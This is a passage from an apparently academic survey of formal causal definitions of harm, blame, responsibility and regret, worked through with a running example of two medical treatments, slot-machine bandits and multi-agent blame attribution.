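For treatment 2, the harm rises from 0.10 to 0.16 once we count the patients whom treatment 1 would have saved. The last 0.04 comes from patients who would have died whatever the doctor did, and who count as harmed only because of pre-emption. Without them, the two treatments would be equally harmful, so on this account the doctors' preference for treatment 1 depends entirely on that 4%.

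The 16% for treatment 1 also depends on the assumption that the treatments' effects are independent. If everyone who dies on treatment 1 would also have died on treatment 2, the but-for count would be 0, and if none of them would have, it would be 20%. We can't determine from survival rates alone which of these cases is true.

### How much harm?

*Quantifying Harm* measures the harm to one person as

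QH = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where o′ is the better outcome in the contrast. If several alternatives pass the causal test, we take the one that gives the largest value. Suppose Alice owes $100 at a restaurant where people usually tip 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. The default is then 0.2. If she has only $5 in cash and leaves $1, she harms the waiter by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of at least $20 does no harm, although he would prefer all $30.

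With a default of 1, each treatment's expected harm equals the share of patients it harms. With a default of 0.5, which is the expected utility of an untreated patient, each death would count half as much, and the expected harms would fall to 0.08 and 0.10.

Changing the default can also reverse a decision. In another example, medication keeps a patient stable, with utility 0.5, while surgery cures him but has a small probability p of killing him. If the default is full health, the medication does 0.5 of harm and surgery does an expected harm of p, so surgery does less harm as long as p is below 0.5. If he has grown used to the medication, the default might be 0.5, in which case the medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.5p. Beckers and colleagues welcome this result because it captures the idea that one should not gamble when a good enough option is certain. But an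 agent that only minimises harm would refuse the surgery even if the risk of death were one in a million.

The paper gives other reasons to be wary of simple averages. People accept a small risk of death to drive at the speed limit instead of 20% below it, but fear equally small risks that are unfamiliar. The paper therefore allows a weighting function w, and replaces expected harm with the sum of w(P(unit)) × QH over all units. For policies that affect many people, it adds a penalty when the harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group.

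Because of the weighting, simplifying a model can change the amount of harm it gives. Suppose w ignores any probability below 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. The deaths after treatment 2 occupy four rows of the table, with shares of 0.06, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.04, so the weighted harm is 0.12. If we drop resistance to treatment 1 from the model, the four rows merge into two of 0.10 each, and the weighted harm rises to 0.20, although nothing has changed for the patients. Weighting the total probability of each level of harm, instead of the probability of each row, would avoid this.

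### Choosing which paths count

In an appendix, Richens and colleagues also define path-specific harm to handle pre-emption. The person asking about harm chooses which causal paths to include. We keep influences along the other paths as they actually were, then compare the action with the default as before.

In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have. The total harm is zero, because Bob would have lost them anyway. To find the direct harm, we imagine that Alice doesn't steal the clubs, but we block the path from her action to Eve's, so Eve still refrains, as she actually did. Bob then keeps his clubs, which means Alice's theft did direct harm.

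If we block the path from treatment to KilledByDisease in the same way, with no treatment as the default, treatment 2 has a direct harm of 0.20 and a total harm of 0.10. Both are zero for treatment 1, because patients who die after it die of the disease. The difference between the treatments is larger than in Beckers and colleagues, who get 0.16 and 0.20.

Richens and colleagues think we need to measure both direct harm and total harm, and they support this with two stories described by the same equations. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a more skilful thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. They judge that the thief harmed Bob and that, in the relevant sense, Alice did not, so they use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting.

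Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result, and ask for a principled way to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who measure treatment effects also sometimes have to choose paths.

The objection has some force, but the default utility can be chosen with similar freedom. For the theft, it could be the utility of having $2. For the shooting, it could be the utility of death by torture, in which case H1 fails and Alice does no harm. Beckers and colleagues defend a choice of this kind for a woman whose rescuer breaks her arm while pulling her from a river, where the default could be that she drowns.

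They also object to the default action itself. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction, using the guideline treatment as the default implies that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, so we can still compare the treatment with no treatment.

Beckers and colleagues also object that, under that baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so no treatment would be preferable to treatment 2. This follows only for an agent that cares about little or nothing besides harm. As the previous section showed, an agent that maximises harm-penalized utility still gives treatment 2 at any harm aversion below 3.

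### Counterexamples to the causal definition

Richens and colleagues argue that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

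The soldier would have died whether or not the officer swam out to rescue him. But the first sharpshooter did not actually fire, and AC2 lets us hold that fixed while supposing that the officer swam out. The second sharpshooter would not have fired either, because there would have been a rescue, so the soldier would have lived. The officer's inaction is therefore an actual cause of the death. The default must be higher than the utility of death, because otherwise the sharpshooter who killed the soldier would not have harmed him. So the officer harmed him too, and H3 doesn't change the verdict.

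Treatment 1 can raise the same problem for the 4% of patients who die whatever the doctor does. Beckers and colleagues say that treatment 1 doesn't cause these patients' deaths, because nothing we could hold fixed would save them. That is true if treatment 2 fails to cure allergic patients. But if treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone and then kills those who are allergic, we can replace treatment 1 with treatment 2 and hold KilledByDrug at its actual value of 0. The disease is gone, the allergic reaction doesn't kill, and the patient lives. Treatment 1 then harms 20% of patients, the same as treatment 2.

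Every patient still has the same outcome under every treatment, so the joint law hasn't changed. To apply this definition, a world model must also get right how each outcome comes about.

One possible reply is to change the definition of causation. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their account carries over to other definitions of actual cause, so a defender could look for one that clears the officer without clearing the drone. But other counterexamples target the default utility, and a better theory of causation wouldn't remove them:

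- Alice keeps her golf clubs, as she is entitled to. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve harmed Bob, so the default must be above the utility he ends up with. But then Alice harmed him too, because he would have been better off if she had given him the clubs. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with the context, but Alice and Eve act in the same one.
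- Bob has $1. Alice steals some money from him by hacking his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and makes up the loss. If the default is $1, H1 fails and the theft was harmless. To count the theft in full, we would have to set the default at $1 plus whatever Alice stole.

The second case seems especially hard to answer, since $1 is the natural default.

Richens and colleagues also reject comparing an action with every alternative. They say that when a drug works less well than another for some patients, we normally call it less effective for them, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues would reply that a doctor with both drugs available has to consider both. They disagree partly about whether we are assessing the drug or the doctor's choice between drugs.

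### Is the definition too hard to compute?

A final complaint is that the causal definition is intractable. AC2 may require a search through every set of variables that we could hold fixed, and 30 variables have more than a billion such sets. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. In the worst case, the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables.

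They don't expect this to matter much in practice. Many cases involve few variables with few values, so a computer can check every possibility. In large policy decisions, many people may be alike enough for one small model to cover them. And where the but-for test is sufficient, there is no need to search through sets of variables. That condition excludes a lot, though, because the but-for test is not sufficient in cases of pre-emption.

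Richens and colleagues say that the definition can't handle even their model of aripiprazole, because doses and symptom scores are continuous. This is a weak example because, although the definition assumes finitely many values, we could round doses to the nearest milligram and scores to the nearest point. The model contains only a dose and an outcome, with no intermediate variables to hold fixed, so we need only find the dose that would have worked best for each patient. The harder problem is knowing how the same patient would have responded to every other dose.

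## How is blame defined, and which versions need counterfactuals?

Suppose a patient dies after treatment 2 and her family blames the doctor. Even if the drug harmed the patient, the doctor may not be to blame, because blame also depends on what the doctor knew and could have done instead. Three formal definitions combine causation, belief and the available alternatives in different ways, and not all of them need counterfactuals.

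### Counting the changes

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes for her was decisive. If she wins 11–0, no single vote was decisive, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused her victory. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) addresses this by defining degrees of responsibility. An act that isn't an actual cause of the outcome has degree 0. A cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on the act.

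If the vote is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, and then each remaining vote for the winner would decide the election. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is already 6–5, nothing has to change, so k is 0 and each of the six who voted for the winner has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0.

This definition relies on an earlier version of Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causes. That version lets us suppose that other variables had values they didn't have, such as five votes for the other side. The modified version in the previous section lets us hold variables fixed only at their actual values.

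Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula naive and considers alternatives, such as 1/2^k or a weight for each variable. In one of his examples, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both back the winner. If each must cast all their votes the same way, the voter with three has no responsibility, because the other always decides the result. If they can split their votes, her degree of responsibility rises to 1/2, because her three votes would be decisive if the other voter split his 4–4. It would still be 1/2 if she had one vote and he had 1,000.

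Responsibility depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knew them. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If that marksman had been certain he was firing blanks, his responsibility would still be 1, but his blame would be 0.

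For the election, we can work out every degree of responsibility from the vote count and the majority rule. Responsibility for a patient's death is harder to work out, because the factors that decide who lives are hidden. Suppose a doctor believes the table of eight units, and her only alternative to treatment 1 is to give no treatment. Any patient who would live untreated would also live on treatment 1, so the treatment never causes a death and its degree of blame for death is 0.

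Of the 20% of patients whom treatment 2 kills, half are robust, so the doctor's responsibility for their deaths is 1. For the other half, the doctor's responsibility depends on which hypothetical situations we allow. If we can hold fixed the fact that the disease didn't kill them, no changes are needed, so the degree of responsibility is also 1 and the doctor's total blame is 0.20.

However, that means imagining a patient who isn't robust and yet survives the disease untreated. Chockler and Halpern say that we may want to exclude such unreasonable settings. If we do, we first have to suppose that the patient was robust, which counts as one change if robustness is a variable in the model. The degree for these patients then falls to 1/2, and the total blame is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

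As with the two counts of deaths in the previous section, only the lower figure depends on how many of the patients killed by the drug were robust. It would be 0.20 if all of them were robust and 0.10 if none were.

### Blameworthiness as added risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the difference an action makes to the probability of a bad outcome. If a is the action, a′ an alternative and φ the outcome, the difference is

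δ(a, a′, φ) = max{0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′))}

In one example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 probability of dying. For doing nothing, δ is therefore 0 for each of the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

Each probability in the formula concerns a single action, so δ needs only interventional agreement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define δ using structural causal models, in which the probability of φ under a is the total probability of the situations where doing a would bring φ about. But the formula does not depend on whether a and a′ lead to φ in the same situations. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, rewrite the probability as P(φ | do(a)) and estimate it from records of past decisions, assuming that the records include everything that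 influenced the choice of action.

The alternative might also have been very costly. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ as

δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N

where c is the expected cost of an action and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The overall degree is the largest value for any alternative. If doing nothing costs Bob nothing, dying costs him 100, and N is 110, his blameworthiness is 10/110, or about 0.09. If N is 1,000, it is 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that how much cost should count is somewhat subjective.

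The cost term can still require counterfactuals. An action's cost is calculated by taking each possible situation and changing only the cost variables to the values they would have under that action. Suppose a drug causes nausea, and nausea matters only to patients who survive. The drug's cost then depends on whether the patients it would make nauseous are the same ones who survive under the treatment they actually get, which no trial can reveal. If the utilities of nausea and survival simply add up, the average amount of nausea under each action is enough to calculate the cost. Hammond and Belle also avoid the problem by using each action's expected utility to measure its cost.

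### Does blame need counterfactual knowledge?

The probability of death is 0.5 without treatment and 0.2 with either treatment. Neither treatment raises the risk compared with doing nothing or with the other treatment, so both have a blameworthiness of 0. Withholding treatment has a blameworthiness of 0.3, if we ignore costs. A doctor could calculate these values from the survival rates. Expected responsibility, however, is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.15 or 0.20 for treatment 2.

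The coarse model with a single severity score also gives both treatments a blameworthiness of 0. But it implies that treatment 2 kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, so it wrongly sets that treatment's degree of blame to 0.

Whether blame needs counterfactual knowledge depends on how it is defined. Blame can be judged from the effects of each action alone if it means exposing people to avoidable risk, but not if it means expected responsibility for what happens. The word "blame" doesn't settle which definition is right, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that others might use "responsible" for what they call "blameworthy". In their sense, for example, an agent who diverts a trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even if he did the right thing.

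"Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility" treats blameworthiness as one of three ingredients of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention, and leaves open how to combine them. It describes causation as purely retrospective and blameworthiness as purely prospective, because blameworthiness depends only on beliefs held before the action. An agent deciding what to do can therefore assess its own blameworthiness without counterfactuals. A court needs them if it also asks whether a doctor's choice caused a patient's death.

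The risk measure has a harder problem when the outcome is certain. Suppose ten soldiers fire live rounds at a prisoner, and each knows that the other nine will shoot accurately. None of them can change the probability of death, so each has a blameworthiness of 0. Chockler and Halpern would give each soldier a responsibility of 1/10 if the bullets hit simultaneously, because the nine others would have to hold fire before his shot became decisive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for a man who votes for a candidate the army would certainly have installed anyway, but they add that in reality nobody could be certain of this. For groups, they suggest judging the group as a single agent, then dividing its blame among the members.

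### Causing an outcome one could have avoided

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody in the firing squad is responsible. He proposes that an agent in control of its action is responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold:

- The action caused the outcome.
- The agent believed that some alternative would either have made the outcome less likely, or have left it equally likely while being less likely to cause it.

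Each soldier meets both conditions. His shot was a cause of the prisoner's death, and although holding fire wouldn't have saved the prisoner, it would have kept the soldier from being one of the causes. Beckers regards responsibility as a precondition for blame. A full account of blame would also have to include how bad the outcome was and what drawbacks the alternatives had.

Beckers argues that the belief condition must consider the probability of the outcome first and use the probability of causing it only to break ties. In an earlier account by Braham and van Hees, an agent is responsible if he caused the outcome and failed to minimise the probability of causing it. Beckers's counterexample is an assassin who can flip a switch that guarantees a bomb will explode. If he leaves it alone, the bomb will still explode with probability 0.6, because a second assassin may flip another switch.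 Because of the wiring, the first assassin has a 0.4 probability of causing the explosion if he flips his switch and a 0.6 probability if he doesn't. Flipping it therefore minimises his chance of being a cause but makes the explosion certain.

Beckers also defines causation differently from Halpern and Pearl. On his definition, a cause must be an action that was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome, or that is linked to the outcome by a chain of such steps. There must also be an alternative action that wouldn't have led to the outcome along the same causal path or part of it. He prefers this definition because of cases like one in which Alice loads Bob's gun, Bob doesn't shoot, and Carol shoots a prisoner only because Bob didn't. On the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, loading the gun is part of a cause of the prisoner's death, but Beckers thinks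 it can't be, because nobody fired that gun.

His second condition is meant to break ties like the one between these two treatments, which both carry a 0.2 risk of death. Suppose the doctor believes the table of eight units and can choose either treatment or none. In a model with separate variables for death from the drug and death from the disease, treatment 2 causes death in 20% of patients and treatment 1 in 16%, as in the previous section. If a patient dies of the allergic reaction, the doctor who chose treatment 2 is responsible. A doctor who chose treatment 1 is never responsible for a death, because going untreated was more likely to be fatal, and treatment 2 was equally likely to be fatal but more likely to be the cause.

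If treatment 1 isn't available, the doctor who gives treatment 2 isn't responsible either, because her only alternative, doing nothing, would have raised the risk to 0.5. She may still have caused the death of a patient who would have lived untreated.

The verdict depends on a small detail of how treatment 2 works. If treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone before killing those who are allergic, treatment 1 also causes death in 20% of patients, for the reason given in the previous section. The treatments then remain tied, and neither doctor is responsible. Like the strict harm verdict, this verdict also depends on the survival rates being exactly equal. If treatment 2 saved slightly more patients, the doctor who gave it would not be responsible, and the doctor who gave treatment 1 could be.

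Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. The benchmark is the action least likely to cause the outcome, chosen from the actions that minimise the outcome's probability. An action's degree is the extra probability of the outcome compared with the benchmark, plus a weight α times any extra probability of causing it. With treatment 1 as the benchmark, treatment 2 has a degree of 0.04α. Withholding treatment causes death in 46% of patients and has a much larger degree, 0.30 + 0.30α. But treatment 2's degree falls to zero if its survival rate is even slightly higher than treatment 1's, so the result still depends on an exact tie.

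### Whose model has to be accurate?

According to Halpern, legal theories have used three sets of beliefs to judge agents: those the agents had before acting, those they should have had, and those they had afterwards.

If we judge the doctor by the beliefs she had, her own model of the disease can be wrong, but our account of her model has to be accurate. If she believed the single severity score, her degree of blame is 0, and on Beckers's definition she isn't responsible, even for the death of a robust patient. This seems too generous, especially for artificial agents. A developer could keep a system from ever being responsible for allergic deaths by giving it a model that doesn't represent allergies.

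Judging agents by what they should have believed at least partly closes this loophole. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the agent ought to have had when judging a drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely, or a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning about a drug's side effects. Clinical trials can supply those probabilities for the added-risk measure. Any doctor who had read reliable trials of the two treatments would put the risks of death at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2.

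The trials alone aren't enough to determine expected responsibility, because the table of eight units and the severity score both fit the survival data. We need other evidence, such as autopsies, to say which model a doctor should have believed.

Blame depends more on what actually happened when it is judged by beliefs held after the event. If a doctor believes the table and a patient dies on treatment 2, the doctor's expected responsibility rises from 0.20 to 1, or from 0.15 to 0.75 on the stricter reading. If the doctor then learns everything relevant about the patient, her degree of blame equals her degree of responsibility. The judge's own model then has to be right about this particular patient, including the cause of death.

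Hindsight also changes what the risk measure requires. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner intend δ to use probabilities held before the action, but suppose we use those a court would have after the death. For this patient, the probability of death under treatment 2 is now 1, and the probability that she would have died untreated is 0.5, so δ is 0.5 instead of 0. For a patient who died on treatment 1, δ is still 0, because he would certainly have died untreated. The two probabilities in the formula now describe the same patient under different actions, one of which never happened, so interventional agreement is no longer enough. The severity score would make δ zero in both cases, which is wrong for treatment 2.

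### Blame among several agents

Many bad results come from a series of decisions by several people or machines. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide blame for a team's poor average performance. The amount to be shared is the difference between the expected return of the best joint policy and that of the policy the agents actually follow. (The return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.)

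Suppose a laboratory could test patients for the allergy, and a doctor could then give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else. This would raise survival from 0.80 to 0.96. But the laboratory doesn't run the test, and the doctor would ignore the result. Neither can improve survival alone, so if each agent is blamed only for the improvement it could have made by itself, neither receives any blame. The Shapley value, a standard way to share costs in game theory, is each agent's contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could improve their policies. Under this method, the laboratory and the doctor each receive 0.08 of the blame.

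Every quantity here is an average return under some policy, so accurate interventional predictions are enough. The difficulty is deciding how to divide the blame fairly. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the Shapley value is the only method that distributes exactly the total loss, treats equal contributors equally, and never lowers an agent's blame when its marginal contributions to the loss rise. But it can also blame an agent more for switching to a better-performing policy. The Banzhaf index, a related measure with different weights, can assign more blame in total than there was loss. The researchers propose a method that avoids these faults but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

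They also consider a judge who is unsure what policies the agents followed. They require that this uncertainty never increase an agent's blame, a rule inspired by the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

Blame for a single event, by contrast, can depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this for agents who each see only part of their environment. They point out that a model that gives only the probability of each next state doesn't determine that counterfactual outcome for a particular run, so the choice of structural causal model can change who is judged to have caused what.

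Triantafyllou and colleagues also argue that existing definitions of causation overlook how agents respond to each other. In one case, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee only if he sees that a bodyguard has already added an antidote. Both act, and the victim survives. On the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the antidote caused the survival, because the victim would die if we held the poisoning fixed and removed the antidote. But without the antidote, the assassin wouldn't have poisoned the coffee. Halpern has dealt with this case by excluding abnormal situations, but Triantafyllou and colleagues construct others where that doesn't help. Their own definition includes variables for the information each agent acted on.

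They compared the definitions in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. In a version where the agents could take 12 actions in total, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition violated one of their conditions on causes for at least two actions in most games. Correcting these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on how responsibility was calculated. These figures come from Gumbel-max models, a family of structural causal models they chose because it rules out certain unintuitive counterfactuals. Another family could predict the games equally well and divide the responsibility differently.

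## Which kinds of regret are counterfactual?

A man dies on treatment 1, but he would also have died without treatment. The treatment did him no harm compared with no treatment, but his doctor may still regret choosing it because treatment 2 might have saved him. Regret compares a choice with the best alternative rather than with a default. Several fields quantify regret, but they define it differently, and only some of the definitions require counterfactual knowledge.

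### Expected regret and hindsight regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly among several actions and learns from the rewards which one pays best. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, gives the usual goal as finding the action x with the highest E[Y | do(x)]. If the agent takes action c, its expected regret for that round is

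max over a of E[Ya] − E[Yc]

Expected regret compares average outcomes, each under a single action, so a world model can get it right by predicting the effects of interventions correctly. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, accordingly list bandits as the typical machine-learning problem on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. If the survival rate is 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with either of two treatments, the expected regret is 0.30 for leaving a patient untreated and 0 for either treatment.

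Hindsight regret picks the best action separately for each patient, and only then takes the average:

E[max over a of Ya] − E[Yc]

In the table of eight units, at least one of the three options saves everyone except the 4% who are resistant and allergic but not robust, so the first term is 0.96. The coarse model with a single severity score gives 0.80, because in that model anyone who dies on one treatment would also die on the other and without treatment.

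| Action | Expected regret | Hindsight regret | Hindsight regret in the severity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Four in five of the patients who die on treatment 1 would have lived on treatment 2. So the doctor whose patient died on treatment 1 has a hindsight regret of 0.8, although the harm to the patient, measured against no treatment, is 0.

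In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information is the average hindsight regret of the best available action. *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) describes it as the loss from committing to one decision before the true costs are known. In one of the paper's examples, someone picks a number z between 0 and 1 and pays c × z, where c is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 1. (A negative payment is a gain.) Since c averages −0.5, the best blind choice is z = 1, which gains 1/2 on average. Someone who saw c first would choose z = 1 only when c was negative, and would gain 2/3 on average. The average regret is the difference, 1/6.

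Once c is known, anyone can calculate the outcome of every other choice, as Alice could with her investment, but nobody can do this for patients.

A good enough diagnostic test would make hindsight regret measurable without anyone having to observe two outcomes for the same patient. The allergy test in the previous section raised survival from 0.80 to 0.96, and this gain of 0.16 equals the hindsight regret of treatment 1. A trial could measure the gain by comparing tested with untested patients. But the gain equals the regret only because the test reveals everything that matters for choosing the best option. A less informative test would give a lower bound on the regret.

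An agent doesn't need the joint law to choose an action, although the joint law affects how much regret there is. The first term of the formula is the same whatever the agent does, so the action with the lowest average hindsight regret is always the one with the highest expected utility.

### A joint law of three outcomes

The hindsight regret of treatment 1 is the share of patients who die on it (0.20) minus the share who would die whatever the doctor did. This is 0.16 if the two treatments work independently of each other. Survival rates alone allow anything from 0 to 0.20, as they do for the share of patients whom treatment 1 harms compared with every alternative.

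Harm relative to a default involves two potential outcomes per patient. Hindsight regret with three options involves three, and knowing the joint law of every pair may not be enough. Here are two imaginary populations in which the survival rates are still 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8:

| Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Share in population A | Share in population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | lives | 0.30 | 0.34 |
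| lives | lives | dies | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| lives | dies | lives | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| lives | dies | dies | 0 | 0.04 |
| dies | lives | lives | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| dies | lives | dies | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| dies | dies | lives | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| dies | dies | dies | 0.04 | 0 |

Any comparison of two options gives the same answer in both populations. In both, each treatment kills 10% of patients who would have lived untreated, and 4% of patients would die whichever treatment they received. Those 4% would also die untreated in population A, but would live untreated in population B. The hindsight regret of treatment 1 is therefore 0.16 in A and 0.20 in B.

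The original example is simpler because everyone who would live untreated would also live on treatment 1. When we ask what could have saved a patient who died on treatment 1, we can therefore ignore the option of no treatment, and we need only the joint distribution of outcomes under the two treatments. But a modeller has to know that treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, and survival rates alone can't show that.

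### When regret changes the choice

Regret theory lets the forgone outcome affect the decision itself. David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed it in 1982 to explain how people choose under risk. In Loomes and Sugden's version, someone who gets utility u, when the other option would have given v, has a total utility of u + R(u − v). The function R is positive when she did better than she would have done and negative when she did worse. To compare two options, we take the difference d between their utilities in each possible state of the world, and average

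Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

over the states. A positive average favours the option whose utility came first in the subtraction. The theory usually assumes that large differences count disproportionately, so that Q(2) is more than twice Q(1).

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, and three drugs whose results we score from 0 to 2:

| | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
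| Drug A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Drug B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Drug C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the three drugs gives every score to a third of patients, so a trial that couldn't tell the kinds of patient apart would find no difference between the drugs. Drug B beats drug A by one point in two kinds of patient and loses by two points in the third. The two-point difference outweighs the two one-point differences combined, so a patient who doesn't know which kind she is prefers A to B, and likewise B to C and C to A. Her preferences are circular, like those in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, although Loomes and Sugden denied that circular preferences are irrational. If all three drugs had the same effect in each patient, she would be indifferent between them.

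So an agent that follows regret theory may need the joint law to make a decision as well as to judge it afterwards. But when the only outcomes are life and death, the joint law doesn't affect a choice between two options. Treatment 1 does better than treatment 2 in 16% of patients and worse in another 16%, so the average of Q is zero. Changing how much the treatments' failures overlap changes both percentages by the same amount, so the average stays zero.

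### Regret inside a known game

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a method for computing strategies in games such as poker. At each point where a player has to choose, the program calculates how much better each action would have done on average than its current strategy. It weights this difference by the probability that the game would have reached that point if the player had tried to get there, which depends only on chance and the other players' strategies. It then shifts its strategy towards the actions with the most accumulated regret.

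Suppose, for example, that the program is playing rock, paper, scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It plays rock against paper and scores −1. Scissors would have won, so the regret for not playing scissors is 2. Paper would have drawn, so the regret for not playing paper is 1. A program that chose in proportion to these regrets would next play scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third.

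The program can calculate what scissors would have earned from the rules of the game, without any data. Poker has hidden cards, but the program has the deck and the payoff for every combination of hands and bets, so nothing has to be identified from data there either. Aldridge says that this quantity and the value of perfect information have only a name in common.

### The casino

A fourth kind of regret falls between expected and hindsight regret. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, a paper from 2015, introduce it with a story about a greedy casino. The casino has discovered that two facts together predict which of two slot machines a gambler will choose: whether he is drunk, and whether the machine is blinking. The four combinations are equally common, and the gamblers don't know that these facts influence them. The casino sets the chance of winning as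 follows:

| Gambler | Machine blinking? | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | no | machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| sober | yes | machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| drunk | no | machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| drunk | yes | machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors randomly assign gamblers to one of two machines and find that both pay out 30% of the time. But gamblers who choose their own machine win only 15% of the time, because the casino pays least on the machine they are inclined to play.

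Standard bandit algorithms don't help, because the machines have the same average payout. Choosing either one therefore has zero expected regret, as defined above. Yet a gambler who always played the machine he was *not* inclined to play would win 45% of the time.

Bareinboim and colleagues therefore replace the usual goal with a new one. If x is the action the agent was about to take, it should choose the action a that maximises

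E[Ya | X = x]

They called this the regret decision criterion, and Bareinboim and colleagues renamed it the counterfactual decision criterion in their later introduction to causal reinforcement learning. For a gambler inclined towards machine 1, the value is 0.15 for machine 1 and 0.45 for machine 2.

The quantity belongs on the top rung of the ladder because it combines two courses of events. The inclination X is what the gambler would do if nobody interfered, and Ya is what he would win after an intervention that may send him to the other machine. But the formula uses only one payout for each gambler, so it doesn't require the joint distribution of his payouts on both machines.

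The best policy based on the agent's inclination does at least as well on average as the best fixed action, because the agent can always ignore its inclination. The two do equally well if no hidden factor influences both the inclination and the outcome, as in the model of the two treatments, where a doctor's inclination carries no information about her patient.

Suppose a doctor unknowingly responds to some sign of the allergy, so she is inclined to give treatment 2 to exactly the patients who are allergic and treatment 1 to everyone else. If she follows her inclination, 64% of her patients live, compared with 96% if she always does the opposite. Her inclination is as informative as an allergy test, but she has to act against it to save more patients.

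Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that a system that replaces a human decision-maker discards the information in the human's inclinations, so it may do worse than a system that asks for them first. They also prove that ignoring inclinations can lead to a loss of at least 0.5 per round in some environments. They point to the casino for the construction, but the loss there is only 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. A casino where the preferred machine never paid out and the other always did would give a loss of 0.5.

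### Randomising after the inclination

Half of the quantities in the criterion come from watching people act freely. Among gamblers inclined to play machine 1, the payout on machine 1 is simply what they win when left alone, 0.15. When there are only two actions, a trial supplies the rest. Half of the gamblers prefer each machine, and machine 1 pays 0.30 on average when the inspectors assign everyone to it. If q is its payout to those who prefer machine 2, then

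0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q

so q is 0.45. With three machines, the equation for each one would have two unknowns, and this method would usually fail.

Bareinboim and colleagues propose an experiment that works for any number of actions:

1. Stop each person just before they act, and record what they were about to do.
2. Choose their action at random.
3. Record the outcome.
4. Average the outcomes for each combination of inclination and action.

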